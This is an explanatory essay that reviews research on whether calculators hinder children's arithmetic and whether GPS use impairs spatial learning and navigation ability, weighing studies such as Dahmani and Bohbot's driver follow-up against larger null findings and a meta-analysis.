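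People remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. *Cognitive Operations and the Generation Effect* describes experiments on one possible explanation, that the benefit comes from doing the mental work that leads to the answer. A child who knows that 6 × 6 is 36 and adds 6 to get 6 × 7 practises a way of working out 42, which a child who reads it from a screen does not. A calculator takes away very little from a child who already knows the answer, because that child has nothing to work out.

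Children eventually need to recall answers without working them out. Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018), in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, call this automaticity and note that it predicts achievement in maths and success in employment. They also describe the testing effect, in which trying to recall something during study makes it easier to recall later. This suggests that children can use a calculator without losing the practice if they guess the answer before pressing the keys.

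The experiment seems to contradict Ellington, who found that weak pupils gained most from calculators, while Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz found that children with little knowledge were the ones who lost. But a weak pupil in Ellington's studies might be fifteen, with years of practice in multiplication, and now be studying equations. The third-graders in the experiment were beginners at the operation the calculator was doing for them. They also had only one class period, whereas a few months of ordinary lessons include plenty of work without a calculator.

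If this is right, a calculator can help a pupil with algebra and hold back a younger one who is still learning multiplication tables. It also makes the Grade 4 result more plausible, because the tables matter most in fourth grade. The link is still indirect, since the experiment tested third-graders after a single lesson and Hembree's finding was about sustained use. Many of the third-graders had also never used a calculator before, and the novelty may have affected how they worked.

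### Calculators from the age of six

In 1986 a group of English primary schools began the Calculator Aware Number curriculum project. Teachers let children explore with calculators from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods of calculation. Foxman and Duffin report that mental arithmetic developed alongside calculator use, and that many children met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual.

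This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Duffin was the project's evaluator and the English schools had no built-in comparison with other classes. An Australian project that ran from 1990 to 1994 compared its pupils with classes that had no calculators, and Foxman and Duffin say it produced very similar results. Both projects gave teachers a lot of support and changed how they taught. The results suggest that children can learn arithmetic well with a calculator available from the start, but they don't show that handing out calculators is enough.

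Comparisons between countries are less useful. In a 1991 study of 20 countries, Switzerland and Korea, whose schools introduced calculators late, did well, while England and the United States, which had liberal calculator policies, scored low in number. But France and the Soviet Union also scored well, and they did not ban calculators. Foxman and Duffin conclude that there is little or no correlation between a country's calculator use and its overall maths performance.

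Policies are also a poor measure of what children do. Foxman and Duffin found that English primary teachers were reluctant to use calculators even when they had free access to them. In a 1995 study, pupils in Singapore and Hong Kong used calculators heavily and scored high, but they were in the grade in which their schools first allowed calculators, so they had learned arithmetic without them.

England's scores in number were already low in 1981, before calculators were widely available in its schools. They fell further between 1982 and 1987, as calculators spread, but scores in probability and statistics rose, so schools may have been spending more time on those topics and less on number. Children in England who did well in number tended to have more experience with calculators. Foxman and Duffin suggest this could be because richer families were more likely to own one.

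The most recent large review, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (2018), led to practical advice. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues looked for good evidence on how to teach maths to children aged 9 to 14 and found 66 relevant meta-analyses, covering more than 3,000 studies of all kinds of teaching. The Education Endowment Foundation, the English charity that paid for the review, reports in its press release *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* that calculators can improve pupils' calculation and problem solving if teachers use them thoughtfully.

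The charity advises that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils should use them more often so that they learn to decide when a calculator is worth using. It also wants pupils to recall number facts quickly, because those who can't may struggle with harder maths later. Ellington is more cautious about the youngest children and would limit calculators to experiment and play up to the second grade, because there is little research on children that young.

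This advice fits the classroom evidence, but the exact frequency is a judgement, since no experiment described here compared daily use with use three times a week. Hodgen and colleagues worked from existing meta-analyses, not the original experiments, so their review isn't fully independent support for the older findings.

The Education Endowment Foundation suggests teaching pupils to estimate the answer to a hard sum before they work it out on a calculator. This could help them notice when they have pressed the wrong key. Researchers have tested whether people notice wrong answers by giving them rigged calculators. Ellington set out to measure how calculators affect estimation, but none of the 53 studies she reviewed had data on it.

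Children generally do not become worse at written sums when calculators are part of ordinary lessons. The evidence for this covers hundreds of comparisons over three decades. However, children who have not yet learned an operation probably learn less of it when a calculator supplies the answers. Schools can largely avoid this by teaching the operation first, or by making sure that children still do plenty of the work themselves.

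### Adults who stopped doing sums

Adults who say that calculators ruined their arithmetic usually learned their tables and did sums by hand for years, but now reach for a phone to split a bill. Any loss of ability would be skill decay, which the school experiments can't confirm or refute. Hembree and Ellington covered children up to the end of high school, and Barton included no one beyond college. The longest of Ellington's studies lasted less than four school years, while an adult may have relied on a calculator for forty years.

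A survey that compared heavy and light users of calculators would produce only a correlation, which could arise because people who dislike sums are likely to use calculators more. Jobs would also affect the results, since a bookmaker who works out odds in his head all day would probably score well whether or not he owned a calculator.

Comparing generations would not solve the problem either. If people of seventy were better at mental arithmetic than people of thirty, they might have kept a skill that the younger group had lost, or they might have had more drill at school. Their scores could also understate what they once knew. Someone who left school at sixteen in 1970, just as calculators appeared, is now about 72 and might answer slowly because of age as much as lack of practice.

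A better study would start with people whose schools had kept their arithmetic scores. Researchers could retest them in middle age without a calculator and see how far each person's score had fallen compared with their classmates' scores. They could then ask half of the participants, chosen at random, to do everyday sums by hand for a month, and see how much of the skill came back.

General research on forgetting makes some decay likely, but Tatel's monthly figures come from physical procedures, so we can't use them to estimate how much arithmetic a person forgets after using it for twenty years. Way0utwest's yearly struggle with volleyball ratios is a believable example of such decay, but it is one person's untested account.

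## What travellers fail to learn when GPS guides them

Researchers who study GPS can take people to an unfamiliar place, give some of them a navigation device, and then test what everyone remembers without a device. Because nobody knew the place beforehand, the researchers don't need earlier records, like the old school records that would settle the question about adults and arithmetic. These experiments measure what people fail to learn about one particular place.

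Psychologists usually divide knowledge of a place into three kinds. Landmark knowledge is knowing what stands along the way, such as a church or a petrol station. Route knowledge is knowing what to do at each point, such as turning left at the church. Survey knowledge is knowing where places lie in relation to one another, as on a map, and it lets a person find a shortcut or get round a closed road.

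Each kind of knowledge needs its own test. For landmarks, experimenters show people photographs of buildings, only some of which were on the route, and ask which ones they saw. For routes, they ask people which way they turned at a building, or have them retrace the route. For survey knowledge, they ask people to point towards a place that is out of sight, estimate the straight-line distance to it or sketch a map. A commuter may walk to the station every day without a mistake and still point the wrong way when asked where it is.

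### Travelling with and without directions

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes an early experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, in which 66 people tried to find six places in a city on foot. The routes were about 145 to 300 metres long, with three turns each. Twenty-two people used a mobile phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. A researcher led the other 21 along each route before they had to find the way on their own. The GPS users walked further and more slowly than the map users and stopped more often. The people who had followed a researcher did best.

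Afterwards, the participants sketched maps of the routes, and Jarrett reports that the GPS users' maps showed less knowledge. Zhang and Li (2024) report in *Effects of Turn-by-Turn Navigation Assistance on Spatial Memory in Large-Scale Environments* that the GPS users drew less accurate maps than the people who had followed a researcher, and made larger errors when estimating the direction back to the start, but did no worse than the people with paper maps. The clearest gap is therefore with a group that had already walked each route once, and the extra walk may explain much of it. Ishikawa and colleagues also suspected that some GPS users were not used to the device.

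In 2013, Gardony and colleagues had the same people explore virtual environments with and without directions. *Motoric engagement, but not decision-making, during encoding influences route memory* (Sivashankar, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that spoken directions came every five seconds, for example "Slightly to the right in 100 ft". Another version of the aid used tones that grew louder as the turn approached. According to Zhang and Li, both words and tones helped people reach their goals more efficiently but left them with a poorer memory of the place. Holly Taylor, one of the researchers, says in Tufts Now's *Dumb and Dumber, Thanks to GPS* (2014) that people were significantly worse with the aid at pointing from one landmark to another and at drawing a map. Differences between people can't explain this, because each person's memory after guided travel was compared with their own memory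 after unguided travel.

In *An exploratory real-world wayfinding experiment* (2021), Ben-Elia randomly assigned drivers to use either a paper map or spoken and visual directions from Google Maps. They drove their own cars to a destination in an unfamiliar residential area. On average, the map users did better on direction, landmarks and the route. Only the difference in recognising landmarks was statistically significant, but it was very large. Zhang and Li mention that the map users had memorised the map beforehand. That should have helped them most with the layout of the area, so it is surprising that their knowledge of the layout was not clearly better.

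In *The Effects of Acoustic Turn-by-turn Navigation on Wayfinding*, Fenech, Drews and Bakdash had people drive the same route twice in a simulator. One group had no guidance on either drive. The other followed spoken directions the first time and then had to repeat the route from memory. The guided drivers were worse at recognising scenes from the drive. Topete and colleagues note that these drivers also took longer when they tried to repeat the route.

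Some experiments find no difference. Zhang and Li conclude that people with turn-by-turn directions learn less than, or about as much as, people with paper maps or direct experience. Some experiments may have found no difference because their tests were too easy. In one by Xu and colleagues, the test covered only three landmarks, so nearly everyone could get a high score.

### Attention, decisions and small screens

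One explanation for the gap is that GPS divides travellers' attention. They have to listen to an instruction or look at a screen, remember the instruction until the junction and match it to the right street. Meanwhile they notice less of their surroundings, and they can't later remember a building they didn't notice.

In 2015, Gardony and colleagues tested whether navigation aids harm memory by dividing people's attention. They distracted people on some virtual trips, both with and without the aid. As a made-up example, suppose people score 70 on a memory test after an ordinary trip, 55 after a trip with the aid and 55 after a trip with a distraction. If the aid harms memory by dividing attention, it should do little further harm to people who are already distracted, so people who have both should still score about 55. If it harms memory in some other way, the two losses should add up, and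 they should score about 40.

The results fitted the attention explanation. The aid impaired memory when people could otherwise concentrate on the trip, but did no further harm when they were already distracted. However, distracted people may remember so little that their scores could hardly fall further, which would produce the same pattern.

Topete and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Hejtmánek and colleagues in which people who spent more time looking at a GPS-like map learned less about the virtual environment and later took longer paths without the map. These people also reported a poorer sense of direction, so weaker navigators may have looked at the map more, which could explain part of the result.

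Another explanation is that guided travellers make no decisions. Without guidance, a person at a junction has to think about how the streets connect to work out where they are, where the goal lies and which street leads towards it. A GPS device works this out for them, much as a calculator gives the product to a child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables. In 1970, long before GPS, Appleyard found that drivers knew the layout of a city much better than bus passengers, who had learned only routes. But drivers both choose the way and steer, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters.

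In *Comparing decision-making and control for learning a virtual environment*, Bakdash, Linkenauger and Proffitt (2008) separated the effects of choosing a route and steering. Some people chose their way through a virtual city and steered, some chose the way without steering, and some steered while following directions, like a driver with GPS. They were then tested on survey knowledge, or knowledge of where places are relative to one another, by pointing towards places they had seen. People who chose the way did about equally well whether or not they steered, while those who only steered did much worse.

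Sivashankar and colleagues seem to contradict this. Fifty students at the University of Bordeaux wore a headset and sat in a swivel chair to explore 12 virtual environments modelled on real cities. In four of the environments the students chose their own way, in four they followed a yellow line on the street, and in four they watched a video of a journey. Each trip lasted 40 seconds. The students then immediately tried to reproduce it, and the researchers measured how far they strayed from the original path.

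The researchers had expected choosing the way to work best, but the students retraced their routes about as well after following the line (the effect size for the difference was 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.31). They retraced routes better after either than after watching the video, with effect sizes of 0.36 for following the line and 0.34 for choosing the way. These effect sizes are scaled by how much the within-person differences varied, so they aren't comparable with the ones for calculators. Because the line lay on the street itself, the students could follow it without looking away or holding an instruction in mind, so it removed their decisions without dividing their attention.

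The two results are compatible if people can learn a route by moving along it but learn the layout of an area mainly by planning. Other experiments partly support this. Löwen, Krukar and Schwering (2019), in *Spatial Learning with Orientation Maps*, report that in a study by Münzer and colleagues, people with computer guidance learned the route well but the layout of the area poorly, while map users learned both well. Sivashankar and colleagues add that the guided people still knew the route less well than the map users did. In a virtual driving experiment by Yount and colleagues, which Zhang and Li describe, drivers who followed a green line on the road remembered the route about as well as drivers with a paper map, but made more errors when picking the correct map of the area out of ten. However, the drivers with paper maps had studied a map beforehand, which gave them an obvious advantage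 in that test.

A 40-second trip is also a poor model of a drive across town, because it gave the students little to remember and they had no time to forget it.

The remaining explanation is the small display, which shows only a few streets at a time and, on many devices, turns the map to match the direction of travel. The user has to piece these views together, whereas a paper map shows the start, the destination and everything between them in one fixed picture. Ishikawa and colleagues noted that their GPS users could not always see their own position and their destination at the same time. Willis and colleagues found in 2009 that people who had learned an area from a mobile map estimated distances less accurately than people who had used a paper map, and proposed that the mobile map users' knowledge was more fragmented.

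Mobile maps may hinder route learning even without spoken instructions. Xu and colleagues gave people at a university a paper map or a mobile map, either with or without voice instructions. People who used the mobile map without instructions remembered the route less well than those who used paper, although the groups did not differ significantly in their knowledge of landmarks or the area's overall layout.

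*Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) compared turn-by-turn directions with a phone map that only displayed the route. Among 195 pedestrians, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they could draw the route afterwards, how many navigation errors they made or how often they looked at their phones. This result fits all three explanations, because both groups had a small screen, glanced at it about equally often and followed a route the app had chosen.

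The evidence for fragmented views is the weakest of the three. A phone map also marks the user's position, so only people with paper maps have to work out where they are. None of these experiments isolated the effect of screen size by showing people the same map on a small screen and a large one. Gardony and colleagues' 2013 result with spoken directions and tones also suggests that the harm can occur without a small map, since sound can distract people and they can follow it without making decisions.

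### Learning from a phone map over three walks

People who use a mobile map do learn something about the places they walk through. In a 2025 paper, *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*, Ying, Hilton and colleagues tested 45 adults aged 20 to 35 in an unfamiliar residential part of Zurich. On three days within a week, the participants walked a route of about 700 metres with ten intersections. A tablet showed the route and their current position on a map they could zoom and turn.

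The table gives the average results after each walk. The score for recognising buildings is d′, which measures how well people tell buildings they passed from buildings they did not, with 0 meaning guesswork. A d′ of 0.69 corresponds to recognising about 63 per cent of the buildings on the route and wrongly claiming to recognise about 37 per cent of the others. At 1.62, the figures are about 79 and 21 per cent.

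| Test | Guessing | First walk | Second walk | Third walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising buildings (d′) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| Recalling the turn at a building | 33% | 54% | 62% | 67% |
| Error in direction from the start | 90° | 51° | 42° | 39° |
| Error in distance from the start | Unknown | 126 m | 111 m | 92 m |

People do learn something about a place while using a phone map. After one walk, they were better than chance at landmarks, turns and directions, and by the third walk they had improved on all four tests.

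But the participants had more reason to learn than most phone users. Before each walk, the researchers told them they would be tested on the buildings, and they had to walk back to the start without the map before the test. If they took a wrong turn, an experimenter called them back to the intersection to choose again. By the last test they had walked the route six times, three of them without the map. Half of the buildings in each test appeared in all three sessions, so participants could have remembered some of them from earlier tests.

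The paper includes no results from an unaided comparison group. The same participants also walked a second route without a map, but Ying and colleagues do not report how much the participants learned there. Those results still would not show what people learn when they find their own way, because the participants followed an experimenter on the second route and had no more decisions to make than with the tablet.

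According to Zhang and Li, a 2022 experiment by Kelly and colleagues gave one group turn-by-turn directions on all four of its simulated drives. The other group had directions on the first two drives and then had to recall the route from memory on the last two. When tested 48 hours later, the group that had always had directions knew the route no worse than the other group. A commuter who follows GPS to a new job for a week may therefore learn the way, even if a single trip would have taught them very little. Neither group learned the route without directions from the start, so the experiment can't show how much faster that would have been.

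### Brain activity while planning a route

A more dramatic claim, that a satnav switches off part of the brain, comes from scans of people's brains as they navigate. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) scanned 24 people while they watched films of walks through Soho in London. The researchers were mainly interested in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for navigation and for forming long-term memories.

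The participants started with little or no experience of Soho. They studied the area for a week and then took a two-hour tour, with tests and corrections along the way. The next day they watched ten films in the scanner, each about four and a half minutes long. In five of the films, they saw a destination and pressed a button before each junction to show which way they thought was shortest. They were right about 80 per cent of the time. In the other five, a prompt told them which button to press. The route in every film was fixed in advance.

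While people were working out the way, activity at the back of the right hippocampus tended to increase when the film entered a street with more connections than the last one, and to decrease when the new street had fewer. At forced detours, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose with the number of possible paths to search. The researchers found neither pattern when people were following prompts.

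This is good evidence that people who follow instructions don't do the same planning as people who choose their own route. But the participants didn't use a satnav in the scanner, and they had already learned the streets. The researchers didn't test how well participants remembered the filmed routes afterwards, so the results can't show that following prompts made them learn less.

Neuroscientist Dean Burnett points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to how receiving navigation directions impacts on the brain* that the hippocampus is always active, and that switching it off for even a few seconds could cause lasting damage. When people don't need to navigate, it lacks only the extra activity that comes with navigating. Everyone in the experiment watched both kinds of film, so the difference in activity reflects what they were doing at the time, not a lasting change in their brains.

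### A place not learned and an ability not lost

Even without the scans, several experiments have found that walkers, drivers and people in virtual environments learn less when they use navigation aids. Gardony and colleagues found the same effect when comparing each person's learning with and without an aid. The size of the loss depends on the kind of knowledge and on how the person would otherwise have found their way. It is probably larger for someone who would have planned the trip on a map than for someone who would have followed a friend.

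These findings are not evidence that the traveller has become a worse navigator. Gardony and colleagues' participants learned more about an environment when they explored it without directions, so they could still learn, and guidance had kept them from fully using that ability. Years of regular guidance might still weaken the ability itself, but these experiments were too short to detect that.

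## Whether regular GPS use weakens the ability to navigate

If years of following GPS directions weaken a person's ability to navigate, that person should find it harder to learn a new place without a device. Researchers can check this by comparing people with different GPS habits, or by retesting the same people after years of use.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), the best-known study on this question, tested 50 young adults who drove in Montreal at least four days a week and retested 13 of them about three years later. It concluded that GPS use probably causes spatial memory to decline.

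An interviewer helped each driver estimate how many hours they had used GPS in their life. The drivers also filled in a reliance scale, reporting how often they had used GPS in various situations over the past month. A second questionnaire, the dependence scale, covered such things as whether they got lost easily or felt anxious without it.

### Two virtual mazes

The drivers explored two mazes on a computer. In the first, 12 paths spread out from a central platform like the spokes of a wheel, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Neighbouring paths formed six pairs, and only one path in each pair led to an object. Drivers saw one pair at a time and chose a path, until they got 11 of 12 choices right.

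People can learn this maze using a spatial memory strategy, which means remembering where the object lies in relation to the landscape, such as a little to the right of the pyramids. They can also use a stimulus-response strategy, which means remembering what to do when they see a cue, such as going left when the pyramids are ahead.

Both strategies work until the researchers change the pairs. Suppose the object is down path 3, which has always appeared to the left of path 4, and now path 3 appears to the right of path 2. Someone who remembers where path 3 lies will still find the object, but someone who learned to go left will take path 2. Researchers call this a probe trial. Each driver had two, with four choices in each, so guessing would give an average score of two out of four. The second trial also tests whether people learn from their mistakes in the first.

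The other maze had eight paths. Drivers collected objects from the four that were open, and then had to find the remaining objects in the other four without re-entering a path they had already used. After they had learned to do this, a wall hid the landscape. They also drew a map of the maze and described how they had solved it. The researchers used these descriptions to score each person's strategy and count the landmarks they had noticed or used.

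### Fifty drivers, then thirteen

The table gives the main correlations with hours of GPS use, followed by Dahmani and Bohbot's confidence intervals in brackets. A negative correlation means that heavier users did worse, or that their scores worsened relative to lighter users' scores.

| Measure | Lifetime hours and score (50 drivers) | Hours since the first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
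|---|---|---|
| First maze, first probe trial | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| First maze, second probe trial | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| First maze, both trials combined | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.01) | −0.15 (−0.72 to 0.50) |
| Second maze, map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
| Second maze, strategy score | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) | −0.27 (−0.77 to 0.44) |
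| Second maze, landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
| Second maze, landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

Among the 50 drivers, most of the correlations between lifetime GPS use and scores are around −0.2. At that strength, a driver whose GPS use was one standard deviation above average would score about a fifth of a standard deviation below average, and GPS use would be associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in scores. Heavier users learned both mazes about as quickly as lighter users.

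The follow-up produced the most striking correlation, −0.68, but only on the second probe trial. Dahmani and Bohbot measure spatial strategy by the combined score on both trials, and the correlation with that score was −0.15 and not significant. Among the 50 drivers, greater lifetime GPS use was associated with worse results on the first trial but hardly at all with results on the second, while the follow-up found the reverse. With only four choices in each trial, one or two lucky guesses can change a person's score a great deal.

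The map-drawing results are better evidence, because heavier GPS users did worse in both parts of the study. In the follow-up, the map scores of people who had come to rely more on GPS had also fallen relative to other people's, with a correlation of −0.64.

The results did not support one prediction, that heavy GPS users would make fewer mistakes when the wall hid the landscape in the second maze. People who had relied on landmarks should have made more mistakes there than people who had memorised a sequence of turns, so heavy GPS users should have made fewer if they rely less on landmarks. None of the five correlations between GPS habits and these mistakes was in the predicted direction, although none was significant either.

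### How strong the statistics are

Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations in their main table and mark 16 as significant because the confidence interval excludes zero. Nine of the 16 come from the first part of the study, which had 33 correlations, and seven come from the follow-up, which had 22.

The researchers used one-tailed intervals because they had predicted that GPS would do harm. An ordinary test checks for an effect in either direction, with a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each. A one-tailed test puts the whole 5 per cent in the predicted direction, so a weaker correlation can count as statistically significant. By the standard formula, an ordinary 95 per cent interval around the map-drawing correlation of −0.22 would run from about −0.47 to 0.06, which includes zero. With 50 people, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or more in size to be significant in an ordinary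 test, and only one of the nine correlations is that large.

For the follow-up, the same formula requires a correlation of about 0.6 for significance, and four of the seven reach that. The intervals look unreliable with so few people. The table marks the correlation of −0.32 for landmarks used as significant, but not the much stronger −0.57 for landmarks noticed. The standard formula would put the interval around −0.32 at about −0.77 to 0.35, which includes zero.

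With 55 comparisons, about three correlations would pass a one-tailed test on average even if GPS habits had nothing to do with navigation. Sixteen passed, all in the direction of harm, so chance does not easily explain them. But the 16 correlations are far from independent, because they come from the same people and many involve overlapping measures. A driver who fails to notice landmarks, for example, will probably also draw a poor map. If the heavy GPS users in this small sample happened to be unobservant, they would score worse on several measures.

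Dahmani and Bohbot calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the original data to see how much a result varies. They say this method has a built-in correction for multiple comparisons. Resampling can provide one if researchers use it to estimate how large the biggest of 55 correlations would be by chance, but calculating a separate interval for each correlation does not correct for multiple comparisons.

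### Did GPS cause the decline?

The follow-up accounts for one important kind of selection. Dahmani and Bohbot adjusted for each driver's original score and original GPS use, so a driver who had always been bad at remembering landmarks would not count as having declined. They also found that driving experience was unrelated to the navigation scores, and that scores on general tests of memory and intelligence had not changed. Memory loss is rare among people in their late twenties, so it is unlikely to have led these drivers to use GPS.

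Other things may have changed along with GPS use. Someone who takes a job with a long commute may use GPS every day and also have less time to explore the city on foot. The correlation would also appear even if all 13 people had improved because they had done the mazes before, as long as heavy GPS users improved less.

The follow-up was also unplanned, and only 13 participants returned because many of the original group were students who had moved away or could not be reached. Those 13 did not differ significantly from the other 37 at the first test, but a comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

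Dahmani and Bohbot asked the 50 drivers to rate their own sense of direction, to test whether poor navigators were turning to GPS to compensate. They reasoned that if so, heavy users should rate themselves lower. The correlation between lifetime GPS hours and self-rating was only 0.07, so they concluded that GPS use more likely came before poor navigation.

This argument depends on self-ratings being a reasonable guide to ability, which they were not in this sample. They were unrelated to every measure from the second maze. In the first maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the two probe trials combined (a correlation of −0.25). Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that these people may have been overconfident. If so, a driver with a poor memory for places could rate himself highly and still use GPS a lot, perhaps because he had noticed that it got him there sooner.

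The paper makes the same argument about the follow-up, which found no significant link between GPS use and a change in self-rated sense of direction. The correlation was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, so the result does not rule out a strong link in either direction.

Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small follow-up and call for a larger study. The warning is easy to miss because their paper's title presents the harm as a fact.

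### A larger study finds no link

In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested about 820 adults in the United States (the paper reports both 817 and 822). They used Dahmani and Bohbot's reliance scale but left out one of its seven questions because they thought it did not measure reliance on GPS.

The researchers tested navigation with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which the player steers a boat to a series of checkpoints. At the start of each level, players see a map with the checkpoints marked, then close it and have to find them from memory. The researchers measured how far each player travelled on four levels, counting a shorter distance as better navigation, and adjusted for how well the player handled the boat on a simple training level.

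People who relied more on GPS did not travel further. The regression coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.03 and a p-value of 0.35. A table in the same paper gives a coefficient of −0.02 and a p-value of 0.41. The minus sign means that heavier users did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Yavuz and colleagues class the effect as equivalent to a correlation below 0.1. They also report that the link with GPS differed slightly between men and women, but the paper gives this difference as significant in one place and not in another.

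The test was sensitive enough to detect other differences. People who played video games for at least ten hours a week navigated better than those who played less. This was probably not just because they were used to the controls, since they did no better on the training level. In earlier research, performance on the harder levels predicted how well people found their way in London and Paris.

The two studies may have tested different abilities. Yavuz and colleagues showed players a map first, so the players had to remember it and keep track of their position. Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers had to work out the maze's layout as they moved through it. The game levels also had few landmarks, and GPS might mainly weaken the habit of noticing landmarks. If so, both results could be right, but GPS would have harmed one part of navigation and left another intact, which is a much narrower effect than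 ruining the sense of direction.

GPS use can weaken navigation ability without a correlation showing up, because people who travel to many new places may use GPS more and also get more practice at finding their way. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* provides some evidence of this. Among 895 drivers aged 65 or over, GPS users drove an average of about 6,900 miles a year, compared with about 5,500 for the others. How often people used GPS was unrelated to their results on tests of orientation and memory. These drivers had used their own sense of direction for decades before GPS became common, so the result may not apply to someone who has had a phone since childhood.

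### Using GPS and feeling dependent on it

Among the older drivers, those who used GPS more did rate their own sense of direction lower. If their measured ability was no worse, they may have used GPS because they lacked confidence. Studies of younger people suggest the same thing, since poor navigation tends to be linked more clearly to feeling dependent on GPS than to using it.

Topete and colleagues questioned 249 students in California. Those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower, with a correlation of −0.56. Only 61 took an unaided test. They followed set routes around a virtual campus, learned the positions of eight buildings, then pointed from one building to another and placed them all on a map. Those who felt more dependent did worse, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation between reported use of turn-by-turn directions and test performance was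 −0.23 and not significant. With so few people, these two correlations are too close to show that dependence matters more than use.

The contrast is clearer in a larger sample. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) twice showed 200 people a video of a walk through a virtual city, then had them locate seven landmarks on a map. Map scores had a correlation of −0.16 with how dependent people felt on GPS and 0.06 with how much they used it to find their way. After the researchers adjusted for dependence and a few other differences, people who used GPS more for finding their way had slightly better map scores.

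We would expect this pattern if people who know they get lost easily say they depend on GPS, since their poor navigation would also lower their test scores. In Dahmani and Bohbot's study of 50 drivers, however, lifetime hours of GPS use were linked to worse scores on more measures than felt dependence was. Topete and colleagues also mention research by Zhou in a real environment, which linked both use and dependence to less efficient routes, fewer shortcuts and less accurate pointing.

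A weakness of all these studies is that they rely on people to report their own GPS use. Miola and colleagues asked participants to keep a diary of their GPS use for ten days, and found no significant correlation between the diaries and the participants' questionnaire answers. If the questionnaires are this inaccurate, a real effect of GPS could look weaker than it is or go undetected.

In the model that Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2019) proposed in *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, long-term GPS use makes people worse at mentally rotating objects and at imagining a scene from another position, and they therefore learn new places less well. But people who have always found mental rotation hard may have turned to GPS for that reason. The study also measured GPS use with a single question. Topete and colleagues found no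 significant link between how dependent people felt on GPS and either spatial ability.

In 2019 Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years took less efficient routes and remembered the shape of those routes less well. According to Topete and colleagues, this held after he controlled for self-rated sense of direction and for abilities such as mental rotation. That makes it less likely that the result arose because poor navigators use GPS more, though self-ratings are a weak control here too. The navigation test had only three trials, so each person's score was not very reliable.

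### What the combined evidence can show

The main meta-analysis includes several of these studies. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. These are the average correlations with GPS use:

| Outcome | Average correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of places | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
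| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

GPS use has a small but fairly consistent negative link with knowledge of places, averaging −0.18. However, this average combines surveys of people's GPS habits with experiments in which some people used GPS to learn a route and then took a test. It therefore partly reflects what people failed to learn on a single trip and doesn't measure how much skill people lose.

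The result for finding the way is even harder to interpret. In most of these experiments, people used GPS during the test, so their ability to find the way without it was not tested. GPS helped in six of these experiments. The interval is also wide enough to include a moderate harm or a moderate benefit.

Miola and colleagues rated seven of the 23 studies as having a low risk of bias, eleven a moderate risk and five a high risk. The 69 per cent in their summary combines the moderate-risk and high-risk studies. They rated Dahmani and Bohbot's study as low risk, but the rating covers matters such as how well researchers describe their sample and handle confounding, so it doesn't mean that the study's follow-up of 13 people gives precise results.

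Only two of the 23 studies, Dahmani and Bohbot's and an experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, measured people over months or years. In the experiment, one group used GPS for three months and another did without. Afterwards the researchers found no difference between the groups in how well people estimated directions or how efficient their routes were. This design comes much closer to testing whether GPS use weakens navigation, because the researchers decided who used GPS. But Miola and colleagues rated the experiment as high risk, and three months may be too short for a well-practised skill to fade.

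These results are compatible with either a small loss of ability from regular GPS use or no loss. A large loss in ordinary young adults is unlikely, because the biggest study found no difference between heavy and light users on a demanding test. The most plausible harm is that heavy users become less inclined to notice landmarks and form a picture of a new place. They might recover this habit quickly by switching the directions off for a few weeks, but none of these studies tested that.

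### The claim that GPS shrinks the hippocampus

The more alarming version of the claim is that GPS shrinks the hippocampus. It is persuasive largely because of research on London taxi drivers, who have to memorise the city's streets to get a licence. Scientific American describes a well-known series of studies that found the rear of the hippocampus was enlarged in these drivers, and more so in those with more experience.

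The findings on taxi drivers suggest that years of intensive navigation can change the brain, but they don't show that an ordinary person's hippocampus shrinks when a phone gives directions. The effects of intensive training can't be used to work out how much people lose by navigating less. Most people who use GPS never memorised a city, so they didn't have the changes seen in taxi drivers to begin with.

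Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that GPS use may affect the hippocampus, though they took no brain scans. They base this on earlier studies, in which people who used spatial memory strategies in these mazes had more grey matter in the hippocampus, and on their own finding that heavier GPS users relied less on such strategies. They call for research to test whether GPS use has this effect.

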